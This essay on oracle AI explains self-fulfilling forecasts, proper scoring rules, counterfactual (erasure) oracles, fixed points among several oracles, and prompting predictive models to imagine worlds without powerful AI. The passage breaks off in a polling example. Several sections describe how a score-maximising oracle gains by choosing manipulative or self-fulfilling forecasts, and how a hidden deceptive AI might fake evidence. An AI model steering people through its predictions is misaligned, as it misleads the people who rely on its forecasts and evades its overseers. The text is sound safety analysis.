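# What counts as an oracle: drawing a line among systems that make predictions

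## What an oracle is and what makes a prediction self-fulfilling

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It doesn't place trades or send messages of its own; people read its answers and decide what to do. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) provides the usual wording, describing an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions." Oracles are attractive because a very capable system limited in this way might be safer than one that pursues goals by itself, and could still do a lot of useful work, especially forecasting.

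An oracle's answers also have effects. If a highly trusted oracle forecasts that share prices will rise, people buy because of the forecast and prices do rise. If it had forecast a fall, people would have sold and prices would have fallen. Some proposals are meant to remove this influence by having the oracle describe a world without oracles. Asking it to do so requires specifying what that world lacks, and therefore defining what counts as an oracle.

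In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein (2023) found it hard to define an oracle cleanly. Many systems already in use make predictions about the future, and some of those predictions bring about what they predict. Their example is the flash crash, a sudden plunge in US share prices in 2010. People's predictions can do this too, as when buyers who expect prices to rise push them up and inflate a bubble. It is not feasible to imagine away every machine that predicts, but capability comes in degrees, and no clear threshold separates oracles from other predictors. Hudson and Treutlein expect any cutoff to remove some things needlessly and leave in others that a forecast could still influence.

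The usual definition does not settle which systems count as oracles, because it describes only a system's output channel. A pocket calculator and a weather model both come close to meeting it. A program that forecasts prices and then trades on its forecasts does not meet it, because trading is an action, although its forecasts directly affect the prices it is forecasting.

Specialists don't all picture the same thing either. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mainly describes a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would ever read the answer. But the paper also says that very weak manipulative oracles already exist, and its example is news aggregators that feed users stories in line with their existing views, which is quite different from answering a question. In the comments under *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, one reader began to suspect that the two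 sides of an argument had different systems in mind. This reader imagined a machine that takes in a plan and reports how it would turn out, while the other commenter was worried about models that developers train on human feedback.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that some event will happen. Often the announcement doesn't affect the event, as with a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. For cases where it does, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a function f, which we will call the reaction function. f(p) is the probability of the event after people react to the forecast p. (Strictly, the paper defines f(p) as what the forecaster believes after announcing p, but the two are the same for a well-informed forecaster.) For rain, the reaction function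 is flat, meaning it has the same value whatever the forecaster announces. When it isn't flat, researchers call this performative prediction.

A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people have reacted to it. If the chance of rain is 70% regardless of the forecast, the only fixed point is 70%, which is the ordinary correct forecast. So a forecast can be a fixed point without influencing the outcome.

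An accurate public forecast can also exist when predicting an outcome makes it less likely. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses an old example from the philosopher Roger Buck, in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch their land to other uses, so the glut never arrives. Suppose the real chance of a glut is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, where p is the announced chance. Announcing 90% brings the real chance down to 18%, but announcing 50% brings it down to 50%, so the 50% forecast is accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a continuous reaction function always has at least one fixed point, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, this is because a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal at least once, though it may do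 so several times.

### Two accurate forecasts and one score

The forecast a system settles on depends partly on how people grade it. If the penalty is the gap between the announced probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, a forecaster can lower the expected penalty by exaggerating. Someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Squaring the gap fixes the problem. The expected penalty is then 0.21 for saying 70% and still 0.30 for saying 100%, and no other announcement does as well as 70%.

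The squared version is the Brier score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not game by being dishonest, in 1950. Statisticians now call a rule proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The forecasting site Good Judgement Open grades its users with the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Developers also train large language models on the logarithmic score, with the sign reversed. From here on, higher scores are better, although Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, where lower is better. A logarithmic score is never above zero, so it improves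 as it gets closer to zero.

Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only if the forecast leaves the outcome alone. Hudson and Treutlein have a small example of what happens otherwise. An oracle has to give the chance of some event A. If it announces 80%, A comes to have an 80% chance, and if it announces 30%, A comes to have a 30% chance. To fill in the rest of the reaction function, suppose that the public treats any forecast of 50% or more as encouraging and anything lower as discouraging, and pays no attention to the exact figure. The expected logarithmic scores, with natural logarithms, are then:

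- Announce 80%: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50
- Announce 30%: 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.61

Both forecasts are accurate. Over a hundred such questions, A would happen about eighty times if the forecaster always said 80%, and about thirty times if it always said 30%. The 80% forecast scores better only because an outcome is less uncertain the further its probability is from 50%. A system that maximises its expected score therefore announces 80%, whether A is a cure or a war. For a system that simply reports its own probability estimate, neither number is better, so something else has to determine which one it reports.

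The example comes out this neatly because of the public's all-or-nothing reaction. On each side of 50% the reaction function is flat, so the scoring rule works there as it should. If the public responds smoothly to the figure, the forecast with the best score is generally not a fixed point at all. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, with readers deciding whether to withdraw their money in the light of the forecast. Their reaction function is

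f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Working out the logarithmic score along this curve puts the best forecast at about 97%, and the real chance of a run is then about 94%. Exaggeration pays again, this time because a higher forecast drags the real probability up towards certainty, where good scores are easier to get. Meanwhile a forecast of 10% would have been perfectly accurate and would probably have left the bank standing.

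Other procedures reach a fixed point without selecting it for anything. In one that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, the forecaster announces the probability that the last forecast produced, and repeats this until the number stops changing. On the bank-run curve, a forecaster who starts at 50% moves down to 10%, and one who starts at 70% moves up to 90%. These results are very different for the bank, but which one the forecaster reaches depends only on where they happened to start, not on any score or goal.

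### Influence, self-fulfilment and choice

Three facts about a prediction are easy to confuse: it influenced the world, it came true because of that influence, and the predictor chose it in order to have that influence. Each can be true without the next, so how we define "oracle" depends on which of them the definition is meant to capture.

Influence is the most common way for a prediction to become self-fulfilling. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that some predictive systems steer the world towards certain outcomes as well as predicting them, and that this gives new responsibilities to the people who build, deploy and regulate them. The paper covers predictive systems in general, not only superintelligent ones.

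*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) lists four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction: someone finds the prediction credible, someone uses it, the thing it is about is sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome happens as a result. A prediction that meets the first three has influence, and one that also meets the fourth is self-fulfilling. In the paper's policing example, a program forecasts a high crime rate in one neighbourhood, and a police captain sends extra patrols there. Whether the forecast fulfils itself can depend on how the crime rate is measured, even if the program and the captain do the same thing. If the rate counts crimes that officers record, more officers record more crimes, and the forecast comes true even if residents behave exactly as before. If the rate comes from a source independent of the patrols,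 and the patrols deter offenders, the forecast defeats itself.

King and Mertens also count a prediction as self-fulfilling when it causes something that would have happened anyway by another route, just as a careless bonfire can cause a forest fire even if lightning was about to start one. This differs from the definition of the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. The looser definition, that a prediction is self-fulfilling if it comes true at least partly because someone made it, seems better here because it is often hard to say what would have happened otherwise. Merton's definition is also hard to apply to probabilistic forecasts, since a single outcome doesn't make a forecast of 80% true or false. In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, Kopec (2011)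 avoids this problem by requiring only that spreading the prediction changes how likely the event is.

Harel objects that definitions of this sort let in too much. In Harel's example, a scholar predicts how many papers a group of open journals will publish, and the prediction is correct only because it is itself published in one of them and adds one to the count. Nobody has to believe the prediction or act on it. Harel thinks a reflexive prediction (earlier philosophers' term for one that affects its own truth, which Harel would replace with "reactivity") requires an agent who reacts to its content, so a prediction can be reflexive only in relation to particular agents. The example is debatable, but the relation to agents matters for defining an oracle, because inspecting a forecasting model will not reveal whether its forecasts are self-fulfilling. A model whose forecasts are harmless in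 a sealed research archive could start a bank run if a newspaper printed them on its front page.

Hudson and Treutlein introduced a pair of terms for how an oracle chooses its predictions. An oracle is consequence-blind if it ignores every effect of its own prediction when choosing what to predict, and consequence-aware if it takes those effects into account. They regard blindness as extremely desirable, because a consequence-blind oracle has no incentive to manipulate anyone. Blindness is a stricter condition than honesty, and it can make predictions less accurate. In the 80%/30% example, an honest forecaster has to take the public's reaction into account to know that either figure would be accurate. A blind one might ignore its own forecast's effect, conclude that A has a 45% chance, and announce that. The announcement would discourage the public, A's real chance would drop to 30%, and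 the forecast would be wrong.

A prediction can be self-fulfilling even if the oracle didn't choose it for its effects. Hudson and Treutlein consider an oracle that has an accurate model of the world, including the computer it runs on, but doesn't recognise that computer as itself. Such an oracle might model a copy of itself modelling another copy, and so on, until it reached a fixed point. They find this worrying because nobody knows which fixed point it would reach, though possibly less dangerous than a system that picks one to serve an objective. King and Mertens observe that people who make and use self-fulfilling predictions also typically don't intend the outcome, because they believe their own actions can't affect it. An AI can also choose a prediction for its effects without the prediction being self-fulfilling. The score-maximising newspaper AI picks 97% for its effect on readers,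 but its forecast isn't accurate.

Past performance may not show whether a system reports its beliefs or maximises its expected score. Hudson and Treutlein assume training on historical data in which the oracle's own forecasts never affected the outcome. Both kinds of system give identical answers on such data, and their answers differ only once people start responding to the forecasts.

The usual definition of an oracle speaks to only the first of the following questions, and a forecaster's capacity to cause trouble depends on all four:

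- Who or what makes the prediction?
- Who reads it, and do they act on it?
- Does the outcome move as a result, and in which direction?
- If more than one prediction would turn out correct, does anything choose among them, and on what grounds?

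## Predicting a world without oracles

The surest way to stop a forecast from changing its own outcome is to let nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke start with a design in which the operators switch the oracle off before anyone looks at its answer. Such an oracle gains nothing by manipulating people, but it also has no incentive to be right, because nobody rewards it for a good answer. This makes the design safe but useless. Their counterfactual oracle solves this problem by hiding only a few answers, chosen at random, and grading only those.

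### Grading only the unread answers

A round with a counterfactual oracle goes like this:

1. Somebody asks about a quantity that a machine can check later, such as a company's share price in three months' time.
2. The oracle gives its answer, which nobody reads yet.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small.
4. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote.
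5. If the draw erases the answer, no human ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle a score.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 in an erased round and 0 in any other. The reward in unerased rounds is zero whatever the oracle answers, so only the erased rounds give it a reason to prefer one answer to another. Its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure E. Nobody has read the answer in those rounds, so F can't depend on it. The reaction function is flat again, and the scoring rule rewards honesty. The oracle has to answer before the draw, so the answers people do read are also estimates of what would have happened if nobody had read them.

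*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument as a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, and the score depends only on the other, where no one reads it. The answer therefore can't affect the score by changing the real world, which removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

All this depends on how the oracle is graded. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic grader, and they stress that the grader needs an outcome to check the answer against. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment in the erased rounds. The oracle must also optimize only its grade in the current round. Hudson and Treutlein point out that an oracle with longer-term goals could distort its answers about the imagined world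 to get easier questions later in the real one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i makes its natural profit of 26 − i, so the first makes 25 and the last makes nothing. If the forecast is public, investors and consumers react, and the company makes 70% of its natural profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a natural profit of 6 and a public forecast of 6 therefore makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and its input was a list of 26 numbers, with a one marking the company and zeros elsewhere. It learned only from erased rounds.

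The network's squared error fell to zero in erased rounds but not in public rounds, because the network had learned the natural profits, and publishing a natural profit as a forecast raises the actual profit by 30%. The mean squared error in public rounds is about 19 if the questions cover the companies evenly. To stay correct after publication, a forecast would have to be 1.75 times the natural profit, since p = 0.7N + 0.6p gives p = 1.75N. For the company with a natural profit of 6, this fixed point is 10.5, and a network that learned from public rounds would have moved up to it.

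The experiment shows that scores from erased rounds are enough to teach a network the unpublished outcomes. It is weak evidence about safety, because a network this small can't represent its readers or plan to influence them. The network would also have learned the same 26 numbers from any record of what the companies earned in those rounds.

A forecast of 6 for a company that then makes 7.8 is also wrong about the world its readers live in. Heitzig (2026) therefore objects, in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world for anyone who will read it. How much this matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes the warnings will prove false because people act on them. An estimate of what happens if nobody hears the warning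 suits that purpose well, but it is less useful to an investor who wants to know next year's profit.

Learning from erased answers is also slow. If operators erase one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from one question in a hundred, and the operators lose an answer they wanted each time. In the variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in a "planning world", the internal model that the system uses to work out its answer, so the operators lose no real answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead puts the condition into the question, by asking how likely an event is if someone deletes the answer immediately. If that assumption completely contradicts the system's training data, the probability is undefined and the system could give any number. As a precaution, the paper suggests having a second copy of the system judge whether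 showing people the answer could cause harm.

### Asking again after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If operators do this because they still want an answer, the first oracle's score comes from a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The operators want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value with both answers hidden, but the first oracle does best by giving E(F | E₁), the expected value with only its own answer hidden.

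Hudson and Treutlein doubt that operators would follow the rule. Operators would probably want answers to all their questions, and would rephrase a question or break it into parts if its answer was hidden. Even a different question can reveal the hidden answer if the two answers are logically connected.

In the example of the company with a natural profit of 6, this would undo the effect of the erasures. Suppose that after every erasure the operators ask an identical copy of the oracle and publish its answer. While the oracle forecasts 6, the operators publish 6, the company makes 7.8, and the oracle learns to forecast 7.8. The operators then publish 7.8, the profit rises to 8.88, and the oracle learns to forecast that. The forecasts keep climbing towards 10.5, the value they would have reached without any erasures.

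### Two laboratories and one price

The same thing can happen when everyone follows the rules. In an example from Hudson and Treutlein, OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle, and both ask about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own forecast, but it has to account for the effects of DeepMind's forecast, which people will see and act on. DeepMind's oracle has to account for OpenAI's forecast in the same way. If one oracle announces a price that isn't a fixed point, the other will predict the result of that announcement and give a different price. They stop adjusting only when both announce the same fixed point.

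Hudson and Treutlein think that having each oracle predict as if it didn't exist would work little better. With n oracles, each one predicts a world that contains the other n − 1, each of those predicts a world with n − 2, and so on. If readers respond to several identical forecasts as they would to one, then with the company's numbers a single oracle forecasts 6, two forecast 7.8 and three forecast 8.88. Each extra oracle brings the forecast closer to 10.5.

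The two-laboratory argument works best if one published forecast moves the price as much as two would. If influence is divided among the forecasters, hiding one forecast does make some difference. An invented model, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows how much. Say that an index of semiconductor prices stands at 60 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that with n oracles each published forecast p adds 0.4p/n to it. If all of them publish the same p, the index is 60 + 0.4p, and the only fixed point is 100. Each oracle predicts as if only its own answer were erased, so it allows for n − 1 published forecasts. If they all give the same answer, that answer has to satisfy

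p = 60 + 0.4p(n − 1)/n,

which works out as p = 60n/(0.6n + 0.4).

| Number of oracles | Forecast from each oracle | Index once all forecasts are public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 84 | 24 |
| 2 | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| 10 | 93.75 | 97.5 | 3.75 |
| Limit as n grows | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A single oracle gives 60, which is what its designers wanted. Ten oracles, each following its instructions perfectly, give a figure most of the way from 60 to the full fixed point. Ordinary training is enough to take them there. If two oracles both start at 60, the index reaches 72 in the rounds that either of them learns from, because the other's forecast is public. Once both forecast 72, the index in those rounds rises to 74.4, then 74.88, and continues towards 75.

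Neither laboratory would see anything wrong in its own records. When one of the two oracles' answers is erased, the index comes out at 75, exactly as that oracle forecast, so the error in erased rounds falls to zero, as it did in the company experiment. As more oracles join, the gap between the public forecast and the outcome also shrinks, from 24 to 3.75. In this setting, growing accuracy is a bad sign, because it means hiding an answer no longer makes much difference to what the oracle predicts.

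This model has only one fixed point, so the worst the oracles can do is approach it. A reaction function with several fixed points is more troubling. On the bank-run curve, for example, a large group of counterfactual oracles would end up near 10% or 90% depending on where their training began, much as forecasters with no erasures would.

The laboratories could fix this by sharing one random draw, so that all the answers to a question disappear together. If two laboratories draw separately and each erases one answer in a hundred, both answers disappear only once in ten thousand questions, which is too rarely to teach the oracles much. With a shared draw, the forecasts in the model return to 60. However, the draw covers only the forecasters who take part. DeepMind and OpenAI would have to take part, but it is less clear whether they should also invite a bank with its own price model or a trade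 magazine whose analysts publish a quarterly outlook.

### Leaving out every oracle

Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the only way to avoid these fixed points is to have the oracle predict a world where oracles do not and cannot exist. Their absence is not enough if people could still build one. Suppose the only oracle in existence predicts a world in which it was never built. It has just been asked an important question, which is strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer to it, so it predicts that people in the imagined world will build another oracle. That oracle would then predict a world without itself, where people build yet another, and so on. The answers pass back along this chain until they reach a fixed point, which the original oracle reports.

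So the imagined world has to exclude all oracles, which requires a definition of "oracle". In the price model with ten equally influential forecasters, the index in a world without oracles would be 60 if all ten count as oracles. If the definition misses one, and that forecaster keeps publishing accurate forecasts in the imagined world, the index would be 62.5. It would be 75 if the definition misses five, and 93.75 if it misses nine. The wording of the question and the real world stay the same, but the answer varies by more than 30 points depending on what "oracle" means.

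Even these figures are probably too favourable, because they don't account for people replacing the missing forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein attribute many of the difficulties with removing an oracle to the pressure on its users to find another system that can make predictions. Suppose the definition catches nine of the ten forecasters, and everyone who used to read those nine turns to the tenth. The tenth now has all the influence that the ten used to share, so the answer goes back to 100 and the definition has achieved nothing.

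One could instead imagine a world where oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers, as if a law of nature prevented it. That world is closer to ours, and people there would have no reason to build a second oracle, since they couldn't read its answers either. We would need a definition of an oracle just as much, to determine which systems' answers are unreadable. People would also still want forecasts, and would look for them wherever the law didn't apply.

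Forecasts of an imagined world become less informative about ours as that world leaves more out. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that a world without any AI might still produce useful alignment research (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend). They don't expect it to produce good policies for delaying artificial general intelligence. People there would have no AI development to delay.

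### A fixed predictor in the oracle's place

Hudson and Treutlein also propose replacing the oracle in the imagined world, instead of removing it, with a much simpler one that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The real oracle then predicts what would happen if people read those probabilities. People in the imagined world still have a forecast to consult, as they do in reality. The simple predictor doesn't model anyone, so there is no chain of oracles predicting other oracles, and nothing searches for a fixed point.

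In the price model, suppose a predictor that always announces 80 replaces each forecaster the definition counts as an oracle. If the definition covers all ten, the answer is 60 + 0.4 × 80 = 92. If it misses five, and those five remain accurate, the answer is 95. If it misses nine, the answer is 98.75. Changing the definition now moves the answer by less than 7 points, so the substitute makes the choice of boundary much less important, at least in this model.

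The drawback is that somebody has to choose the 80. A predictor that always announced 20 would give an answer of 68, and the method doesn't determine which figure to announce. A figure close to the fixed point keeps the imagined world realistic, but choosing one requires already having a rough idea of the answer. Hudson and Treutlein warn that giving the oracle any control over its replacement would be risky, although they think people could specify a particular model quite easily. A forecaster who announces 80 while the index stands at 92, and never revises the figure, might also lose people's trust and soon its audience, and demand for substitutes would then return.

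### No rounds to learn from

Erasure's great practical advantage is that the erased rounds really happen. Developers can hide an answer, wait and see what the price does. They can't run a round in a world where oracles are impossible, so they have no outcomes to train on. In 2023 Hudson and Treutlein wrote that nobody knew how to train for this counterfactual, and that the counterfactuals people had some idea how to implement were less safe than certain others. A draw shared by every laboratory would probably be the closest substitute that developers could train on, but it would hide only the answers of the laboratories that joined.

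An oracle that predicts an imagined world may still understand the real one, including its own existence, but have the job of describing a different world. Erasure training aims to produce this kind of oracle. Hudson and Treutlein compare it to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer to impress friends. An oracle can likewise describe an imaginary world while choosing its words for their effect on the real one, so a counterfactual oracle isn't necessarily consequence-blind.

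The alternative is an oracle that tries to predict the real world but doesn't know that anyone will read its predictions. Hudson and Treutlein would prefer this for safety, because such an oracle is consequence-blind, but they expect it to be much harder to build. Developers would have to find and remove everything in the system that represents its own existence, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the system could never infer that it exists. It might infer this just from learning that machines can make predictions.

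The result is also hard to check, because nobody can look up what semiconductors cost in a world without oracles. A wrong answer therefore brings no penalty. Hudson and Treutlein worry that training could then favour an imagined world that is easy to predict over one that is accurate. This would bring back the preference for predictability that made self-fulfilling forecasts dangerous.

### Conditioning on a world with no powerful AI

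Instead of training an oracle specially, developers could prompt a model that already predicts text with a description of a world without oracles. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this approach, treating a large language model as a predictor of whatever would turn up in its training data. On this view, a prompt is evidence about what sort of world would contain such a text, and the model predicts what would come next in that world. Developers can't stipulate a fact, such as that no other oracle exists, and can only supply observations, like news reports, that make it likely.

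Hubinger and colleagues first consider describing a world where people ignore the model's predictions. But people seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so a world where they do must be unusual, perhaps because a deceptive AI has already taken over. A better version is close to the erasure design. People commit in advance to let a random number generator, ideally a quantum one, decide whether they look at the prediction, and the prompt then describes a draw that tells them not to. Even an unlikely draw can happen by chance, without an AI takeover to explain it. But the model receives only a report of the draw, and someone might have tampered with the generator. An unlikely draw could also convince people in the predicted world that they were living in a simulation, which might change how they behave.

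Hubinger and colleagues regard other predictors as the more serious problem. Even if everyone ignores the model's output, a second model may predict what that output would have been, and people may read the second model's prediction. This is the same situation as with the two laboratories, and Hubinger and colleagues see no clean way to make a model ignore every such case.

Similarly trained models create a further difficulty. One model's answer is evidence of what the others will answer, so an oracle can still have a reason to prefer one fixed point over another when its own answer is erased. Recall event A, for which 80% and 30% are both accurate forecasts. Suppose two near-identical oracles forecast A, and one forecast is erased before the public reads the other. The oracle whose forecast is erased has no causal influence on A, but if it reasons that the other will give the same figure,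 it still expects a better score from 80% than from 30%.

For these reasons, Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain "no powerful AI systems at all". Excluding only malign systems was enough to address a separate danger they had already considered, that a model might imitate a malign AI's output. Avoiding self-fulfilling predictions requires the stricter condition, because a benign predictor can reflect another model's forecasts as easily as a malign one can.

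Excluding all powerful systems from the imagined world partly avoids the problem of defining an oracle. Nobody has to decide whether a powerful chatbot that can also send emails only answers questions, because it is excluded either way. But "powerful" also needs a threshold on the same gradual scale of capability. The condition also excludes powerful systems that never forecast anything, while leaving in all weak and human predictors. A crude price model that traders trust could still cause a self-fulfilling fall in prices.

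To make a world without powerful AI believable, the prompt has to include something that held AI back. Hubinger and colleagues suggest disrupted supply chains, a steep rise in the price of computing power, a catastrophic solar flare or a natural disaster that destroys chip factories. They also consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to continue their work. The event can be undesirable, but the model mustn't assign it too low a probability.

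They worry mainly about unlikely conditions. A predictive model infers the most probable explanation of the text it is given, and if that text describes something very improbable, a strange explanation can become the most probable one. They compare this to finding an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the best guess would have been that outstanding human players had played it, but in 2022 it would almost certainly have been a computer. For the missing AI systems, the strange explanation is that a superintelligent AI already exists and has faked the evidence.

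Some invented numbers show how quickly this can go wrong. Suppose the model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an AI exists, and assumes that the AI would be certain to fake whatever observations the prompt contains. The chance of a hidden AI after reading the prompt then depends on how likely those observations were to come about honestly:

- 1 in 10: about 1%
- 1 in 1,000: about 50%
- 1 in 100,000: about 99%

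Developers who add more and more improbable evidence that the world has no powerful AI may therefore get a prediction from a world controlled by one. They may not know when they have added too much, because that depends on the probability the model assigns to the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned an advanced theory of international politics and assigns a very low probability to a major nuclear war, when the people writing the prompt do not.

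Asking about the past avoids some of this. A model that predicts a time before it was built can't affect what happened, and superintelligent AI was less likely to exist then. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cautious version, in which developers train the model only on older data and ask about the period between the end of that data and the model's construction. This wastes recent data and covers only a short period. In a bolder version, developers train on all the data and then describe to the model a past that never happened, such as a nuclear war in 2020. They find this very promising if the model generalises well, but a model with data up to 2022 would have evidence that there was no such war, and might treat the description as fiction or as the work of a deceptive AI. In either version, the model might also assume its own existence and predict a past that leads to it. The past had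 no powerful AI, but it did have stock markets, opinion polls and professional forecasters, so whether it was a time without oracles depends on whether any of those count.

A world without powerful AI has become harder to imagine when the question is about the present or the near future. Even in early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues showed a GPT-3.5 model writing an article on the future of AI and ending it with a note that the author was an AI writer. In 2026 Heitzig acknowledges an AI assistant's help in producing a paper about oracles. A forecast for a world without AI has to leave out the systems people now use to write, program and do research, along with everything people have done differently because of them. A forecast of semiconductor prices in such a world would be of little use to the two laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, because much of the demand for advanced chips comes from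 companies like them that train and run AI systems.

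## People and markets: bank runs, polls and the 2010 flash crash

People can make self-fulfilling predictions without AI. The standard example is a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank that is doing well in 1932 and could quickly turn much of what it owns into cash. One Wednesday a rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and the bank fails by the end of Thursday.

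Nobody in the story has special knowledge or a model of the economy, but a rumour is enough to start a run because banks lend out most of their deposits. Even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once, so a depositor who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

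### Beliefs that start out false

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", which then makes the false belief come true. A "definition of the situation" is what people believe is happening. The bank run is an example because the bank was solvent until the rumour started.

Racial discrimination, Merton's main subject, follows the same pattern. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that they broke strikes. The excluded workers had few other jobs open to them, so many did replace strikers. Merton points out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions admitted them, which suggests that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking. It matters in cases like this that the original belief was false, because the believers can cite the outcome as proof that they were right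 all along.

The condition works less well when several predictions could each come true. On the bank-run curve from earlier, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once a newspaper prints them. Whether the 90% forecast starts out false depends on what depositors already expect. If the paper printed 10% yesterday, then 90% is false until the paper prints it, and vice versa. Merton's definition picks out only the forecast that changes people's minds, but the belief they already hold can be just as self-fulfilling. Merton observes that the bank's stability had depended on depositors trusting it to pay, so their existing belief was helping to keep the bank sound.

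An example from Heitzig has the same difficulty. The founder of a startup asks an oracle how likely the company is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. Announcing either 10% or 90% makes that forecast come true. Announcing 80% does too, but only precariously. If the company's chance would have been 10% had nobody asked, Merton's definition would count the 90% forecast as self-fulfilling and the 10% forecast as merely true, although investors' reactions would keep either one correct. The definition therefore draws the distinction in the wrong place for anyone worried about how the oracle picks between the two forecasts.

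Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid whichever road they expect to be busy are hermits. Trackers can panic or stay calm, and either way their expectations turn out to be right, but when hermits all expect the same thing, they tend to prevent it.

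Harel keeps a version of the falsity condition but compares two periods instead of two possible worlds. A theory is self-fulfilling if its predictions were false before the relevant people believed it and true afterwards because they believed it. Researchers can check this against records, whereas nobody can observe what would have happened to Merton's bank without the rumour. But Harel's version can't classify a belief that people have held for as long as the records go back, such as their trust in a sound bank. The looser definition, which requires only that a prediction come true partly because someone made it, covers both the panic and the trust.

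Asset bubbles work the same way as bank runs, with buying in place of withdrawing. Each buyer only has to expect that others will pay more later, so a bubble can form without a published forecast.

The exact wording of a market prediction can determine whether it fulfils or defeats itself. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely the predictions of a recognised and influential market oracle are to be self-negating. Suppose a share costs $100 and a trusted oracle forecasts a price of $110 in a year. Buyers who want a return of about 5% will now pay up to $105. If they still trust the forecast a year later, the price may well reach $110, as forecast. But if the oracle had instead forecast that anyone buying after the announcement would make 10%, the same buying would have proved it wrong, because a rise from $105 to $110 is a gain of less than 5%.

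### Whether a public forecast can be correct

Merton mentions the opposite case only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy" that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails. Some writers before and after him saw the influence of forecasts as a reason to doubt that anyone could forecast social events at all. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the argument to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928. Morgenstern held that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and so invalidated the forecast. The philosopher Karl Popper had similar doubts. He called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", which the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists among the later names for Merton's idea. In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will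 kill his father, and his parents' attempt to prevent this leads to the killing.

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered these doubts in one paper, and Herbert Simon answered them in another. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which nobody acts on, from a public one, which can change events. If a correct private prediction is possible, then by the fixed-point argument given earlier, a correct public one is possible too, as long as the quantity has a lower and an upper limit and the reaction function is continuous. Grunberg and Modigliani applied this result to prices. Simon applied it to election forecasts, where voters may join the side that is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the side that is behind (an underdog effect).

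Take an election with two candidates. A pollster privately expects candidate A to get 52% of the vote, but knows that each published percentage point above 50 will win A another 0.3 points, and each point below 50 will cost A 0.3 points. These figures are invented. If the pollster publishes p, the result is

f(p) = 52 + 0.3(p − 50).

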